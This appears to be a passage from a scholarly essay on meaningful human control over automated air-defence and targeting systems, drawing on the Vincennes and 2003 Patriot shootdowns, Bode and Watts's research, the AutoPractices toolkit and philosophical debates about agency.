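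The spectrum also seems to conflict with the idea of distributed agency. If nobody can separate the human and machine contributions to an action, it is odd to place that action on a line between the two. Bode herself warns against treating machine agency as separate from people, who design the software and label its data. The spectrum makes more sense as a measure of how much difference a person's judgment can make within a practice.

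An army could test that in a simulator. It would show officers recordings of friendly aircraft and of real missiles, and label half of each kind "missile" and the other half "unknown", with everything else on the screen unchanged. The results might look like these invented figures, which give the number of vetoes in every 100 countdowns:

| What the track was | Labelled "missile" | Labelled "unknown" |
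|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 10 | 70 |
| Real missile | 6 | 30 |

When the label was "unknown", the officers vetoed 40 more launches per hundred against friendly aircraft than against missiles, so their own reading of the track made a large difference. When the label was "missile", the gap was only 4. The same officers at the same console would therefore be at two different points on the spectrum, depending on the label. The outcome also doesn't divide neatly into a human part and a machine part, because how much the officers' reading matters depends on the label, just as the area gained by making a field a metre wider depends on how long the field is.

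The gap is a better measure than the total number of vetoes, because an officer who vetoed at random could have many vetoes but would have no gap. A small gap could mean either that the officers ignored what was on the screen or that nothing there distinguished an aircraft from a missile. Repeating the test with the label hidden would help show which. Even then, the result would describe a practice rather than any particular officer, and people in a simulator know that nobody will die. The test would also cover only the last 15 seconds. Bode stresses that these practices happen in many places at once, so the army would need another test for the people who decide when the software should label something a missile.

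### What the console and the label did

An investigator could put the officer's 15 seconds into Suchman's four columns. In the version with a veto, the second column is empty, because the officer did nothing that the battery could register. The battery's designers had decided that 15 seconds without a veto meant it should fire, much as the copier's designers had decided that a closed cover meant the user was ready. The battery would have fired the same way whether she had judged the track to be a missile, had frozen, or had looked at another screen.

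The "confirm" key adds a keypress to the second column, but the battery still can't detect whether the officer looked at the track first. If she freezes, however, the battery now doesn't fire, so the friendly aircraft survives, which it would not in the other version. The two versions are therefore different arrangements, even if most officers press the key routinely.

The officer also saw only a small part of the battery's work. The software's confidence about the track may have been near total or barely above what it needed, but she saw the same word either way. Suchman describes Charles Goodwin's study of archaeologists who classify soil by holding a wet sample behind holes in a colour chart. Real soil never quite matches the standard colours, but the archaeologist can see how far off it is. The officer had only the equivalent of the colour's name. Like Garfinkel's students, she may have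 found reasons to believe it, for instance that the track was fast and low, as a missile would be. Her training encouraged her to use the label as Bohr's walker uses a firmly held stick, to learn about what lay beyond it, but to catch the error she would have had to examine the label itself.

On this account, the officer and the battery shot down the aircraft together, in an arrangement that other people had designed. Changing any one of the label, the default or the officer might have prevented it, and the investigator can test each change separately in a simulator. For Suchman, the people who chose the wording, left out the degree of certainty and set the battery to fire unless someone objected would have to answer for those choices.

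The investigator should also be careful about judging the officer by the manual. Suchman observes that people who trust a set of instructions tend to blame failures on the way someone carried them out. If the manual tells officers to "monitor the track", the investigator may conclude that this officer failed to monitor it. Before accepting that, the investigator should seat an experienced officer at the same console, replay the recording, and ask her to point to anything on the screen that would have shown the track was friendly.

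## Practice-based studies of control over weapons

Real crews have faced much the same choice as the invented officer. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Official investigators questioned the crews, reviewed the recorded data and published at least some of their findings. Scholars who study practices have since used these cases and accounts of more routine military work to argue about how much control people really have over weapons.

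### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the advanced Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis could fire automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, authorised this launch himself, so a human was in the loop by any definition. According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

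The radar data recorded by the ship's computers showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up, and one sailor had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought this sailor had probably picked up a military aircraft back at the airport. The large screen in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and call it out. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

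The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They had received intelligence warnings about F-14s at Bandar Abbas. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since stressed that captains must protect their ships and need not wait for the other side to shoot first. Fogarty concluded that after the report of an F-14, a crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his expectations, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

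The computers had the correct altitude and the crew got it wrong, though people often cite this case as a warning about automation. Giving people a larger role would not obviously have saved the airliner. A better display might have, and so might a crew that had practised recognising harmless aircraft during combat.

### The Patriot shootings

The US Army uses Patriot, a ground-based missile system, against aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's descent towards the battery resembled that kind of missile's flight path.

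A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and when they sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, they got no answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. They fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary gives several reasons why nobody caught the mistake:

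- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the board thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

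The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre explains that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Nobody intended to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

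The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the main phase of the war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

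Any competent investigator would look for technical faults such as a failed transponder or badly chosen criteria. The practice-based approach is more useful for explaining why the people who were there to catch such faults didn't. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to judge the system's label, and their training course had taught them little about wrong labels. Their position was very close to that of the invented officer.

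### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that these accidents belong to a longer pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and described how manufacturers added automatic functions to them through successive upgrades. They roughly gauged how much control an operator could have by how quickly the system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once. They also examined four failures in detail: the two described above and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

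Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them, and that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. It lacks substance at the moment of firing, because the systems are too fast and complex for anyone to deliberate. It has also come to mean less over time, as each upgrade gave the machine a little more to do. Operators are left with a few impossibly hard tasks, and Bode and Watts think militaries have unintentionally set them up to fail.

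On this account, the usual description of an operator who "can always abort" relies on two assumptions. One is that she knows enough about what is happening around her to make a judgement. The other is that she understands how the software picks out and ranks threats well enough to question it. Bode and Watts found that these assumptions do not always hold. They therefore propose three conditions for meaningful control over a particular shot, in addition to the ability to call it off:

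1. The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. She understands the situation sufficiently.
3. She is able to scrutinise the system's choice and does not over-trust it.

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado seem to have failed all three, through no obvious fault of their own. Rogers failed the second because his crew gave him false information.

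The catalogue is good evidence that designers have handed more functions to machines, but weaker evidence about what operators do, because both indicators describe the equipment. A battery that can engage many targets at once may never face more than one. In 2003 there were few incoming missiles, but the crews still worked under procedures designed for a large attack. If anything, this supports the emphasis on practice, since the crews' habits were a bigger problem than their workload.

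The four detailed cases are all failures, which is reasonable for studying how control fails, but they can't show how often it fails. Estimating that would require studying occasions when an operator looked at a wrong label and held fire, and these rarely lead to a public inquiry.

### From what crews do to what states accept

Bode developed the theory behind this in a 2023 article, "Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity". She uses "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate that guides what people do. Scholars of international relations often look for norms in public debate, where diplomats and campaigners argue over a text. Bode argues that norms also emerge from the work of people who design weapons, train others to use them and operate them.

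For air defence, the process would go roughly as follows. Engineers decide what the screen shows and how long the operator has to respond. Instructors teach crews how far to trust the label, and crews practise this until it becomes routine. Other states buy similar equipment and train their crews in similar ways. By the time diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, militaries had been operating such systems for decades. In Bode's view, they had already set a low standard for how much control is acceptable, though no government or treaty had stated it.

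The evidence for the practices is fairly strong, but the step from the practices to a norm needs more support. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished habits from rules. Everyone in a group may go to the cinema on Saturday nights without there being a rule that they should. There is a rule only if people criticise those who don't go and regard the criticism as justified. By this test, limited human control is a norm only if people treat it as proper, however common it is.

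Bode has a good case that people have come to accept defensive weapons such as Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun, and Israel's Iron Dome. In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that humans assess every target and authorise every weapon release. The only exception he made for defensive systems such as Phalanx was that a human does not acquire the target. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate "within the bounds of meaningful human control".

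The official inquiries are evidence that the norm is not firmly established. If it were, one would expect investigators to regard the Patriot operators' small role as normal and look for the fault elsewhere, but the Defense Science Board treated that role as part of the problem. Bode and Watts reply that such criticism led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment of whether more automation was desirable. That is a fair point, but militaries may be continuing to automate because they see no alternative, rather than because they think a small human role is appropriate. In 2019 the director of the US Missile Defense Agency said that, at the speeds involved, there was no answer other than to use artificial intelligence.

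Bode also relies on states' silence about existing weapons. The University of Southern Denmark, summarising her report with Hendrik Huelss, says that the UN talks left out questions about the quality of human control over existing air-defence systems. This silence might mean acceptance, but it might also mean that states privately worried about their weapons and wanted to keep them out of a treaty. It partly ended in 2026, when the chair of the talks explained that what matters is what a weapon can do, a criterion that seems to cover many systems already in service.

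It is harder still to show that the practice caused the acceptance. Fast missiles could explain both why militaries automated their defences and why other people accepted it. Studying weapons that give their operators more time could help separate these explanations. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, can often wait for a person to decide. If states accept equally weak control over them and cite air defence as the precedent, Bode's argument becomes much stronger. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts have since examined whether the development and use of these weapons since the 1980s has affected norms of human control.

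The campaigners also said they accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx because the systems shoot at munitions and not people, work in fairly controlled surroundings, and can be overridden by an operator. Accepting a weapon for those reasons doesn't commit anyone to accepting a machine that seeks out and attacks soldiers in a city. So there is decent evidence for a norm about missile defence, but not yet for a general norm about the use of force.

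### Targets the pilot may never see

In most bombing, unlike in air defence, the crew knows the target in advance, as the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof showed in "Lifting the Fog of Targeting" (2018). She traced the steps NATO forces take to select and attack a target, and asked who decides what at each step.

A commander sets the objectives. Analysts identify possible targets and check the intelligence about them, while lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the damage it would do to nearby people and buildings. A commander approves the strike and assigns it to a unit. The pilot becomes involved near the end, and other people then assess the results. If her bomb is satellite-guided, she may receive coordinates, release it above the clouds and never see the building it hits.

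Ekelhof concludes that control over bombing is spread across the whole organisation, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the last person before the explosion. If only the pilot's control counted, much ordinary bombing would already lack meaningful human control.

Bode and Watts come close to the opposite conclusion, because they consider the interaction between operator and machine at the point of use decisive. But the two studies are about different kinds of work. Planners with one to three days can examine a particular building, and the pilot can reasonably rely on them. In the Patriot case, nobody had examined that particular Tornado before the crew had to deal with it. Earlier decisions covered only how the software should classify things that moved like it. If nobody has judged the individual target earlier, someone at the console has to do so.

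When many people share control of a weapon, a mistake can spread among them. Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022), in *A choking(?) engine of war*, recount a case from Afghanistan that the geographer Derek Gregory analysed. In 2010 the crew of a Predator drone, based in Nevada, watched three vehicles for about three hours while in touch with special forces on the ground and image analysts in Florida. They called the vehicles a "convoy" and the adolescents in them "military-aged males", and took praying as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people, who turned out to be civilians.

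Unlike Rogers, these people had plenty of time and could look at video of the people they were discussing, but they still fitted what they saw to what they expected. More time and more people will help only if at least one person is inclined to doubt what the others say.

### What people did in Operation Iraqi Freedom

Ekelhof described how the targeting process is meant to distribute decisions. Danielsson and Ljungkvist studied what people did when it didn't run as planned, using the American-led air campaign in Iraq in 2003, the same war as the Patriot shootings. They chose this campaign because it seemed an unlikely place to find human agency. The process was highly standardised and fast, and forces sometimes destroyed a target within five minutes of detecting it. Some scholars have argued that in such a process the agent is the process itself rather than the people in it.

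The researchers used Schatzki's theory of practices to look for two kinds of agency, one that keeps the practice going and one that challenges it. They also found mixed cases between these two, so their scheme has four types.

The clearest example of keeping the practice going comes from the cell that matched aircraft to targets. Its planners expected to work 12-hour days, but the campaign moved too fast and plans kept changing after they were sent out, so the cell switched to working round the clock. The goals and rules stayed the same, but the routine would have broken down without this improvisation.

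At the other extreme, Australian pilots refused on around 40 missions to drop their bombs on targets that American commanders had assigned, often because they thought the risk to civilians was too high. One squadron leader said each pilot had refused between one and six times.

Conduct in the mixed cases was less admirable. When ground troops called for urgent air support at night, crews sometimes struck without the usual legal review because nobody had woken the lawyer. When damage reports fell behind, staff assumed from the pilots' reports and the type of weapon that bombs had hit their targets. Some aircrews disliked returning with unused bombs, so they went from one controller to another looking for something to hit and pressed them for "dump targets", such as abandoned vehicles.

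These pilots were exercising agency too. Danielsson and Ljungkvist show that a highly organised process still leaves people room to act, but people can use that room to look for more targets to bomb, which is a risk of giving them more agency.

It also matters whose practice one has in mind. The Australian pilots defied the American commanders, but they had their own rules of engagement, their forces checked every target the Americans proposed, and Australian commanding officers sometimes initiated the refusals. From Canberra, the pilots may have appeared to be doing their job properly. Their refusals are no less significant for that, but they suggest that people find it easier to refuse when they belong to another group that will back them up. The invented officer, alone with her crew's habits, had no such group.

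Danielsson and Ljungkvist took their evidence second-hand from military "lessons learned" reports and earlier books, and partly from a newspaper story for the Australian refusals. They did so understandably, since targeting records are often secret. But lessons-learned reports mostly record events that someone thought worth reporting, so they might omit a pilot's quiet decision to fly past a doubtful target. The examples therefore show that these kinds of agency existed, but not how common each was.

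### A toolkit from 49 participants

If practices can lower the standard of control, they may also be able to raise it. The AutoPractices Project, led by Bode, based its recommendations in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) on this idea. The team recruited 49 people with political, technical, legal, military or civil-society expertise, who took part through a survey, interviews or one of two workshops and could comment on a draft. The participants included Wood, who thinks people can control a weapon by limiting it beforehand, and Kozlovski, who worries about choices that reasons don't settle.

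The result is 54 sets of practices, arranged by nine stages in the life of a military AI system. The project took the stages from a model by the standards body IEEE and says they may overlap. The recommendations include:

1. Before development, decide what the system is for and where nobody should use it.
2. In research and development, record the gaps and biases in the data and involve users in designing the screen.
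3. In procurement, check that the product serves the military's objectives and not just the seller's.
4. In testing, use independent auditors, and test whether people understand the system as well as whether it works.
5. In education and training, practise questioning the output and responding to failures.
6. In political and strategic planning, explain the system's limits to decision-makers and consider whether using it could escalate a conflict.
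7. In operational command, keep the system within the circumstances it was designed for.
8. In tactical use, let people slow the system down or override it, have several operators review a target, and log what happens.
9. On review, reuse or retirement, retest the system after updates and tell the developers what went wrong.

The AutoPractices Project condenses this into four pieces of advice: set boundaries early, keep information flowing between the people involved at different stages, train them continuously, and plan concretely how to put the practices into effect. Some participants thought the definition of agency behind the toolkit was about the moment of use, yet most of their suggestions were about the early stages. They evidently thought that other people settle much of what an operator can do before she looks at a label.

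The evidence that these practices work is mainly the participants' experience. They said which practices they thought would help, and the toolkit labels each one with the aspect of agency it should strengthen, but it doesn't compare crews that follow the advice with crews that don't. The project was also based on the assumption that people should strengthen human agency, so its conclusions would not have included that a particular weapon would be safer with less of it.

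Some indirect evidence supports the recommendations. The British board's findings about the Tornado match several of them, particularly those on training for false alarms and limiting software to the expected setting, and militaries already use many of the practices with other equipment. But this evidence shows only that the recommendations address real problems. Armies could test some of them cheaply in a simulator by checking whether crews trained to question labels tell friendly aircraft from missiles better than ordinary crews.

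### How much control is enough?

A critic can accept all of these findings and still object that describing what people do can't settle what they ought to do, which is the main question. Researchers can describe how operators supervise a battery, and how that came to seem normal, without showing whether operators should supervise it that way. Bode argues that practice has set a low standard, but to call it low she needs another standard to compare it with.

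Bode and Watts have a partial reply. They argue that studying existing weapons can show which parts of human control are crucial, because serious harm follows when those parts are missing. They arrived at their three conditions this way, much as a doctor learns what a vitamin does by seeing patients who lack it. The reasoning assumes that shooting down airliners is bad, which nobody in the debate disputes.

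This method is better at identifying what control requires than how much of each element is needed. The second condition, for example, requires "sufficient" understanding of the situation, but the method doesn't establish how much is sufficient. Suppose that giving the crew an extra 20 seconds would save one friendly aircraft in a war but let one more missile through to a barracks. Fieldwork can help to estimate both effects, but choosing between them requires a moral or legal judgement about what risks to impose on whom, which the crew's customs can't provide.

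Some choices are easier, however, and an army can make them without first agreeing on how much control is enough. The board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, although the enemy was Iraq. Narrowing the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have would have made friendly aircraft safer without much reducing the battery's protection, provided that the intelligence was good.

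## Is agency a capacity of a person or a feature of an arrangement?

The AutoPractices Project wants militaries to strengthen human agency, which treats agency as something people have and can have more of. But Bode, who leads the project, has written that agency in military work arises from the interaction of people and machines. If agency belongs to the interaction, it isn't obvious what it would mean for an officer to have more of it.

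Intention-based accounts, free-will accounts and some practice-based accounts treat agency as a capacity of a person. Other practice-based accounts treat it as a feature of a whole arrangement of people, equipment and habits.

### The case for a capacity

Suppose an office is freezing. The thermostat and the building manager both helped make it cold, but the staff complain only to the manager, because she can understand the complaint and act on it. This is easy to explain if agency is a capacity that she has and the thermostat lacks.

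Chai and Railton's robotic vacuum cleaner has several of the seven capacities they list, yet nobody blames it for sucking up an earring. They say that more sophisticated agents can also communicate, reflect on themselves and regulate their conduct by norms. Blame depends mostly on these further capacities, since there is little point in blaming something that can't recognise that it broke a norm.

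Treating agency as a capacity also explains how someone can remain an agent while idle. An officer on a quiet night shift may affect nothing, but she can still veto a launch, which is why the army put her there. The same goes for people whom others prevent from acting. The philosopher James Griffin based human rights on a capacity for agency that he thought people have whatever their social position. On this view, a slave-owner wrongs an enslaved woman partly because she is able to run her own life and he won't let her.

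### Soltanzadeh's case for impact

According to the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), Sadjad Soltanzadeh thinks that capacity-based accounts can neither explain how people and machines interact nor guide the governance of technology. He has three main reasons.

People often need equipment to do the thinking that supposedly makes them agents. A radar operator's judgement that something is approaching depends on the radar as well as on her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition seems to require tracing an outcome back to an individual, and Soltanzadeh concludes that nobody can do this for such joint work. But the condition is about what someone understands, so it doesn't require the operator to have produced the judgement alone.

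Soltanzadeh also points out that working with machines can erode people's abilities, through automation bias and lack of practice. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a supervisor's abilities stay the same. But this erosion is hard to describe without mentioning capacities, since an officer who can no longer read an unlabelled radar picture has lost a capacity.

His third reason is the strongest. An officer can stay alert and step in, but she can also get tired, frightened or distracted, and no army can employ one set of abilities without the other. So the human ability to reason does not guarantee that reasoning will determine what a particular person does. This objection applies to rules that only require a human to be present. It applies only partly to Fischer and Ravizza, because they examine the mechanism that actually produced an action rather than everything the person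 was capable of.

Soltanzadeh proposes defining agents by their impact instead. The impact must be on the people who attribute agency. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because it plays no part in anyone's activities, but a die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. He distinguishes six channels of impact: setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing and regulating. In the missile battery, the commander sets the goal, the radar senses, the software evaluates and the interceptor acts. Engineers and lawmakers had their impact earlier, through design and regulation.

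Soltanzadeh recognises agents at every level, from a single radar to a whole military, whereas Latour reserves agency for combinations of people and things. If only the operator and her radar together are an agent, the same reasoning implies that only their unit is, then only the army, and then only its alliance. Soltanzadeh's view avoids this problem and is an improvement, because an investigator can examine the unit without giving up questions about the operator.

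Soltanzadeh also thinks agency comes in degrees. A commander who orders a soldier to fire usually has more agency than the soldier, because the commander sets the goal. But if the commander simply follows the software's recommendations, Soltanzadeh says the software has more agency than the commander. A capacity theorist would say the commander can still judge but isn't doing so. An advantage of this description is that it shows what to tell the commander, which is to use his own judgment.

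### A landslide, a speed bump and a committee

On Soltanzadeh's account, a landslide that buries a road and forces a village to take a detour for a month seems to be an agent, because it affects people's activities. He might accept that, since he accepts dice as agents, but "agent" then means little more than a cause that matters to someone. Chai and Railton more usefully distinguish a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and dodge immediate threats, from a grain of sand, which just goes where the current carries it, even if the two follow the same path. The landslide is like the grain of sand, because it has no goal and wouldn't change course to reach one if something blocked it.

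Soltanzadeh's account deals better with Latour's speed bump. It draws attention to the bump's effect on drivers and, through design and regulation, to the engineers and councillors who put it there. It also implies that the bump is an agent for a driver who slows down because of it, but not for one who would have driven slowly anyway. Soltanzadeh accepts results like this. In his own example, an ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for a colleague who ignores them.

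This is harmless for speed bumps and ultrasound machines, but he applies it to people too. A technician whose ideas one company ignores and another adopts has a different status as an agent in each. If agency is impact, the officer on the Vincennes who warned of a commercial flight had little or no agency in the decision to fire. Investigators would surely want to record that he judged the situation well and spoke up, and that the failure lay in what happened to his warning. To do that, they need to distinguish his ability from his influence.

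Both sides can count committees as agents. Suppose three officers must decide whether to put a battery in automatic mode, which the rules allow only if an attack is likely and the software's labels are reliable. The first officer thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that an attack is likely, and the third thinks only that the labels are reliable. If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass two to one and it chooses automatic mode, although two of the three officers think it shouldn't.

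Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases of this kind to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, and Chai and Railton also allow for this. For Soltanzadeh, the committee is an agent because its decision has an impact. The landslide also has an impact, but only the committee can consider an objection and change its mind. It has that capacity because of how its members are organised.

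The committee example therefore shows that "capacity" and "arrangement" are compatible. Whether agency is an ability or an effect is a separate question from whether it belongs to individuals or to larger wholes. Soltanzadeh's best arguments concern the second question. They show that investigators should look beyond individuals, but investigators can still look for abilities when they do so.

### Three definitions from one research group

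Bode and her colleagues have defined human agency in at least three ways since the start of 2025. In her January 2025 policy brief, she used Ahearn's phrase "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act", added that agency involves making choices oriented around the capacity to practise reason, and described agency as distributed.

The AutoPractices Project's toolkit of January 2026 gave a more demanding definition for people who work with AI systems. It requires the capacity to do all three of these things:

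1. understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context
2. deliberate and decide on suitable action in time
3. act in a way that can affect how the system is used

In speaking notes for a United Nations meeting in Geneva on 16 June 2026, Bode (2026) called agency "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". This was her own wording, not a UN position.

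A person can have agency under one definition but not another. The officer who presses "confirm" because she sees the label "missile" acts intentionally and affects the outcome, so she seems to have agency by the June 2026 definition. By the toolkit's definition she probably doesn't, because she has no idea how often the label is wrong and no time to find out. A government that copied only the June definition into a regulation would therefore have a much weaker rule than one that used the toolkit's. However, it would be unfair to make too much of the June definition, since it is one phrase in notes for a short talk and Bode went on to warn about nominal control.

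The more serious question is whether agency can be both a capacity and something distributed between people and machines. For the most part, the group seems to treat agency as a capacity that people have, and to use practices to explain how much of it they can exercise. The toolkit says that what people do throughout a system's life can diminish or strengthen human agency, which makes sense only if agency is something other than those practices. In the brief, Bode also called moral agency a capacity and wanted humans to "remain capable of exercising their agency". This fits the modest claim that people need practices to have certain abilities.

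The division of labour doesn't cover everything in the brief, where Bode drew on a way of thinking that locates agency in the relations between people and things, not in either of them. That is a claim about what agency is, and it conflicts with calling agency a capacity of people. The view is still current. The abstract of *Who acts?* (2026), a paper scheduled for a conference eleven days before Bode's talk in Geneva, describes agency as "jointly constituted by humans and AI systems". One way to remove the conflict would be to say that people and machines jointly produce decisions, and to reserve the word "agency" for what people can contribute to them.

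Ahearn herself warns, in a passage quoted in Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency*, that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured" and that it isn't useful to speak of having more or less of it. This is a further difficulty for Bode, who borrowed Ahearn's definition for a project that aims to strengthen agency. Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, much as Barnes thought of choice as a status. They have a point about the general word. But the toolkit breaks agency down into abilities, and it is reasonable to say that someone has more or less of an ability. For example, whether an officer can tell an airliner from a missile in 15 seconds doesn't depend on whether anyone regards her as an agent.

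### Testing the operator or the organisation

An army that thinks of agency as an individual's capacity will test its officers and retrain those who do badly, while one that thinks of it as a feature of the arrangement will test consoles, deadlines and crews. Either army could waste a lot of money if the problem lies in what it didn't test.

Comparing existing crews seldom shows whether the person or the arrangement is at fault. The captain of the Sides may have been right about the Iranian airliner because he was a better judge than the captain of the Vincennes, but he also had different equipment and a different crew, and his ship wasn't fighting gunboats at the time.

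An army could learn more by moving people around. Suppose that in tests with simulated tracks, officers at a northern base catch 60 of every 100 wrong labels, while those at a southern base catch 20. The army sends some northern officers south for six months and keeps testing them. There are three simple possibilities:

- They go on catching about 60. The ability has travelled with them, and the southern base should look at its officers' training.
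- They drop to about 20 at once. Something at the southern base, such as its screens or deadlines, prevents even capable officers from catching mistakes.
- They start near 60 and sink towards 20 over the months. They brought the ability with them, and the local way of working wore it down.

Newcomers may try harder for a while, so the army should also test officers who move between two similar bases. Even then, the first result would show only that the officers now carry the ability with them. They may have gained it from the northern base's practices, as a practice-based account would predict.

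The same reasoning applies to the common proposal to restore control by adding a trained person, which works only if skill was what was missing. Under the toolkit's definition, someone who lacks any one of the three elements lacks agency. Training can teach an officer which aircraft the software tends to mislabel, and it may help her decide faster, up to a point, but it can't repair a broken veto key.

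Design choices can also limit an operator in ways that training would not fix. In its workshops, the AutoPractices Project asked participants to imagine designing a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles that would help operators identify targets. In one version, the vehicles choose which data to send, which limits what the operator can understand because she sees only what the software has selected. In the other, they send everything, but the network is slow, so the data may arrive late and leave her less time to decide.

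### What evidence can settle

Experiments like the exchange of officers can show how much performance depends on the person, how much on the arrangement, and whether one changes the other over time. The answer will probably differ from job to job. A pilot may fly about as well after moving to another squadron, while how well a clerk checks credit scores may depend almost entirely on how many files her branch gives her.

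Whether the ignored officer on the Vincennes had agency in the decision to fire depends on how we define agency, and no experiment can settle it. Everyone can agree that he judged correctly, spoke up and was ignored. We can call his judging and speaking up agency, or withhold the word because he was ignored. Soltanzadeh more or less says that this is a choice of definition. He doesn't claim to have discovered the universal truth about agency, and wants a concept that helps explain how people and machines interact. He also accepts that the capacity-based approach suits human rights. Chai and Railton similarly note that people define agency differently for different purposes.

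The capacity definition seems the better choice for an accident investigation, as long as investigators recognize that equipment and colleagues can enlarge or destroy the capacity. They can then assess separately whether an officer was able to judge the situation and whether the officer had any influence over it, since the two failures call for different remedies. Soltanzadeh's six channels are still a good checklist for finding everyone and everything that affected the result.

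The choice of definition does not decide who or what should be held responsible. Soltanzadeh leaves open whether only agents can be responsible, and whether all agents can be. A manufacturer that says its software "has agency" in his sense is saying only that the software affects what people do. It would need a further argument to show that the software, and not the manufacturer, should be held responsible for the result.

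## Does approving a machine's output, or failing to veto it, count as acting?

On Davidson's account, the officer who presses "confirm" fires the missile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would answer that if she presses it by reflex, she is present but not in control. Under the majority's test in the Australian tax case, she may not have made a decision at all. All of them could agree that she moved her finger on purpose, but they disagree about what else has to be true of her when she does.

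Experiments can help answer part of this question. Psychologists have measured whether people still feel that an outcome is their own doing when a machine has done most of the work. Other researchers have counted how often people notice that a machine is wrong before they go along with it.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people about it, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Intentional binding is an indirect measure. People judge an action and its effect to be closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and two colleagues asked people to press a key that sounded a tone a moment later, and to use a clock to report when each event happened. The participants judged the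 keypress to be later than it was and the tone to be earlier. When the researchers made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the two events seemed further apart.

Haggard later worked with a French team that applied the measure to automation. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them skilled at controlling an aircraft, to supervise a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared in the way, the simulated one needed a new heading. The researchers varied how much of the work the machine did:

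1. The participant chose the heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The machine chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
3. The machine chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The machine did everything, and the participant watched.

A message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, and the participant estimated the delay. Each participant did nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

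The more the machine did, the longer the delay seemed and the lower people rated their own part. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.84, where −1 would mean that one always fell in proportion as the other rose, but each person's correlation came from only four pairs of numbers.

The first three levels are the most useful for the battery case, because the participant pressed the same button in all of them. The officer with a "confirm" key is roughly at the third level. The results suggest that pressing a key feels less like one's own doing when a machine has already made the choice. This fits Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, since someone who chose the heading knows why the aircraft is turning without having to look. The results don't count against Davidson, because his account of agency doesn't depend on a feeling. The experiment doesn't cover the officer with a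 veto, because participants at the fourth level had no way to stop the machine.

There are several reasons for caution besides the small number of participants. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task, but only after seeing the results. At the fourth level, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound rather than their own keypress, so the researchers had changed two things at once. Busy people also tend to judge intervals as shorter, and participants who had to choose a heading were busier.

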